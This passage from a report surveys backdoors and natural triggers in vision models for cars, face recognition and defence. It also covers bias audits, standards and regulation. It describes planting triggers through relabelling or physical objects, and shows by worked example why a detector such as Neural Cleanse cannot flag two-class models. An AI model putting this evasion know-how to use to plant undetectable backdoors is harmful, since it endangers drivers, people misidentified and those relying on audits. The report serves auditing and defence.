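Other researchers fooled products on the market without tampering with them first. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the opposite lane. In 2020, the security company McAfee slightly altered a 35 mph sign, and the camera of a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph. A newer version of the same supplier's camera didn't make the mistake. Both were controlled tests of particular products, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone could do this in traffic. They show that a vehicle can have weaknesses much like a backdoor even if its supplier is honest and nobody has tampered with its training data.

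Group disparities exist here too, at least in research models. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street scenes in which they had labelled people's age, gender and skin tone. The detectors missed a 20.14% higher share of children than of adults. Children are smaller and cover fewer pixels, which might explain part of the gap. The study doesn't show whether cars on sale have the same problem, since carmakers may use better models and combine them with other sensors.

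Suitable images are easier to get for road vehicles than for medicine. Carmakers record large amounts of video from their vehicles, researchers have published driving datasets, and an auditor can photograph road signs without seeking consent. An auditor who also had the model could run trigger inversion or test suspected cues, but the model is harder to get because the carmaker or its supplier usually treats it as a trade secret. Weight analysis worked very well on TrojAI's road-sign classifiers, but the detector had reference models with the same architecture, which nobody outside the company has for a carmaker's own network.

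The classifier is also only one part of the vehicle. A car's camera captures a sign in many frames as the car approaches, and the car's software may compare the result with a speed limit from its map. These checks can correct a mistake in one or two frames, but they give less protection against a trigger that works in nearly every frame, especially if the map is out of date. An auditor therefore has to test the whole vehicle as well as the model, ideally on a closed track.

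### Who sets the rules for cars

Several standards cover the safety of AI in vehicles, but the way they divide the problem could leave gaps. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system misreading a sign in low sun, and shortcuts belong in this group. A planted backdoor is a security problem, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, applies the safety standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard.

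A natural trigger fits none of these categories neatly. If a sticker can fool a model that nobody has tampered with, the model has a safety weakness, and somebody who puts the sticker on a sign to exploit it is carrying out an attack. If separate teams handle safety and security, each might expect the other to look for such triggers.

Standards like these are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In Europe and many countries elsewhere, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity part of this approval, and in the EU it has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must show that they manage security risks throughout the vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. An approval authority could therefore ask how a carmaker checked a purchased sign classifier for backdoors.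 The AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to vehicle approval law.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate a defect and order a recall, but normally only after the vehicle has gone on sale. A carmaker that buys a vision model has more power than the regulator before then, because it can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't allow an inspection.

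### Testing faces that vendors never see

Face recognition has a long-running public audit that needs neither the weights nor the training data. Developers submit finished software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs it on its own computers. They don't have to reveal how the software works, and NIST never gives them the test pictures, so they can't train on them.

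In an identity check, the software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, it accepts the pictures as the same person. For a group $g$, the false match rate is

$$\mathrm{FMR}_g(\tau)=P\big(s(x,x')\geq\tau\mid x,x'\text{ show different people from } g\big)$$

This is roughly the chance that a stranger from the same group could use someone's passport. The opposite mistake is a false non-match, where the system rejects the rightful owner.

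Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) compared these errors across groups in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures were mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits and pictures taken at border crossings.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes more. At a factor of 100, an algorithm that accepts one in 10,000 strangers in one group accepts one in 100 in another. Rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were also higher for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for other age groups. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

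Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, probably because their developers trained them on more East Asian faces. NIST couldn't confirm this because it didn't have the training data. The gaps between demographic groups also varied widely from one algorithm to another, so a border agency can learn little from an industry average about the product it wants to buy.

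Such differences also appear in software that police use. In December 2025, the UK government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the face search tool for the country's police database. The tests measured how often a search returned a match for somebody who wasn't in the database. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The overall rate for Black people obscures a large difference between women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group, but the tool misses more of the people police are looking for.

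Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to footage of a shoplifter. Williams is Black, but one false match can't show whether a racial disparity in the software's accuracy caused the error. The officers failed to check the match properly, so the software was only one cause of the arrest.

NIST's tests can measure a disparity without showing its cause. Like any test on clean images, they can't rule out a backdoor. A buyer also has to confirm that the delivered software is the version NIST tested.

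Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021) showed that physical objects can trigger backdoors in face recognition models. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, they photographed ten volunteers with ordinary objects, such as sunglasses, and trained models to respond to the objects. Some objects worked very well, but earrings worked poorly, apparently because the models relied mostly on the centre of the face. Four existing defences against digital triggers largely failed against the physical ones. The experiment used a small group and the researchers' own models, so it doesn't show that any product has such a backdoor.

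Searching a face recognition product for a trigger is harder than searching an ordinary classifier. Developers often train the network to sort pictures into a fixed set of people, then discard the classification head because customers need to recognise new people. This leaves no classes for Neural Cleanse to test as targets and no head for HTell to probe. An auditor could instead enrol a few volunteers and search for a pattern that makes many strangers match one of them. The auditor would have to guess whom the attacker wanted to imitate, though a trigger that makes any two people match would be easier to find.

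Public agencies are in a good position to require tests because they have suitable images and can set conditions of purchase. NIST can't force a developer to take part in its evaluations, but an agency's contract can require a NIST evaluation or a test on the agency's own images. In the EU, some biometric systems will also need an assessment by a notified body.

### The soldier with a patch

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the standard defence example, a hypothetical model that separates possible soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker trains it to treat anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian. The patch is an ordinary object, so nobody has to alter a picture, and the attacker's own troops can choose to wear it only when they want to avoid detection.

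The attacker can plant such a trigger by changing only labels, as in the experiment that relabelled photographs of forks as cicadas. Reese and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor. The training pictures would show real soldiers with real patches. Anyone with the training data could see the wrong labels, but an army that buys the finished model may never receive the labels.

Neural Cleanse can't flag this model, however small the trigger is, because the model has only two classes. Suppose the smallest patch that turns soldiers into civilians has a mask of size 18 and the smallest for the other direction has size 100. The median is 59, and both values are 41 away from it, so the median absolute deviation is also 41. The anomaly index is

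$$\frac{|18-59|}{1.4826\times41}\approx0.67$$

Any two different sizes give the same index, far below the cut-off of 2, because the gap between them cancels out. The same applies to classifiers that sort moles into benign and malignant or X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. Other tests that look for one unusual class among many have a similar problem. For example, the Q-test on the final layer's weights needs at least three values.

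A search with a fixed success threshold can still work with only two classes. DeBackdoor flags a model if a small pattern changes nearly every answer, without comparing classes. Every picture outside the target class, "civilian", shows a soldier, so a patch that makes the model label soldiers as civilians would change nearly all of those answers. A trigger that works only on stop signs would be harder to find, because it wouldn't change the answers for other signs. The auditor has to limit the size and position of the pattern, because a large one could cover the fatigues and make "civilian" a reasonable answer. The search would also need a template for a patch on moving, folded cloth.

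A patch that works might also be a natural trigger, for example if the training pictures included civilians wearing similar badges as fashion. Either way, the model shouldn't go into service until somebody has repaired and retested it.

An army that buys a model from a contractor or downloads a backbone may lack the training data but still have many clean images of its own soldiers, bases and vehicles. It can keep these images secret and test the model on them inside its own network, much as NIST tests face recognition. TrojAI also hid its test models from the teams that built the detectors. Reese and colleagues explain that this prevented people from helping the software by examining the models by hand.

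Model-only inspection is more useful earlier, when an analyst screens downloaded models before anyone connects them to secret images. It also helps when the buyer has few images of the target, such as an opponent's new vehicle. In defence, a screen that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because a military opponent has more reason than most attackers to design one that evades known detectors.

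The armed forces can require an inspection through their contracts. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team to attack their own AI systems, or use a certification body, before they deploy models in critical roles. This recommendation isn't legally binding, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. The public record of backdoors in military systems is also hard to judge, because an army that found one might not announce it.

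| Use | Documented artefacts | Who holds suitable images | Feasible inspection | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Product: ink dependence in a skin classifier. Research models: hospital cues, underdiagnosis of some groups, planted triggers | Hospitals, under privacy law; manufacturers hold their own training and test sets | Model-only screening by outsiders; tests of cues and group errors inside hospitals | The FDA in the US; notified bodies in the EU; hospitals as buyers |
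| Road vehicles | Products: altered signs and road markings that fooled unpoisoned systems. Research models: planted triggers, more missed children | Carmakers and suppliers; public driving datasets; anyone with a camera | Trigger search if the supplier gives access to the model; track tests of the whole vehicle | Approval authorities in Europe; carmakers as buyers; the US regulator mainly after sale |
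| Identity checks | Products: large differences in false matches between groups. Research models: planted physical triggers | Police, border and visa agencies; NIST | Error rates by group on pictures the vendor never sees; trigger search only with adapted methods | Public agencies as buyers; notified bodies for some systems in the EU |
| Defence | No public case in a product; IARPA's patch is hypothetical. Research models: planted triggers, natural weaknesses | Armed forces and intelligence agencies, often in secret | Model-only screening of downloads; trigger search and tests on secret pictures inside the buyer's network | The armed forces, through contracts |
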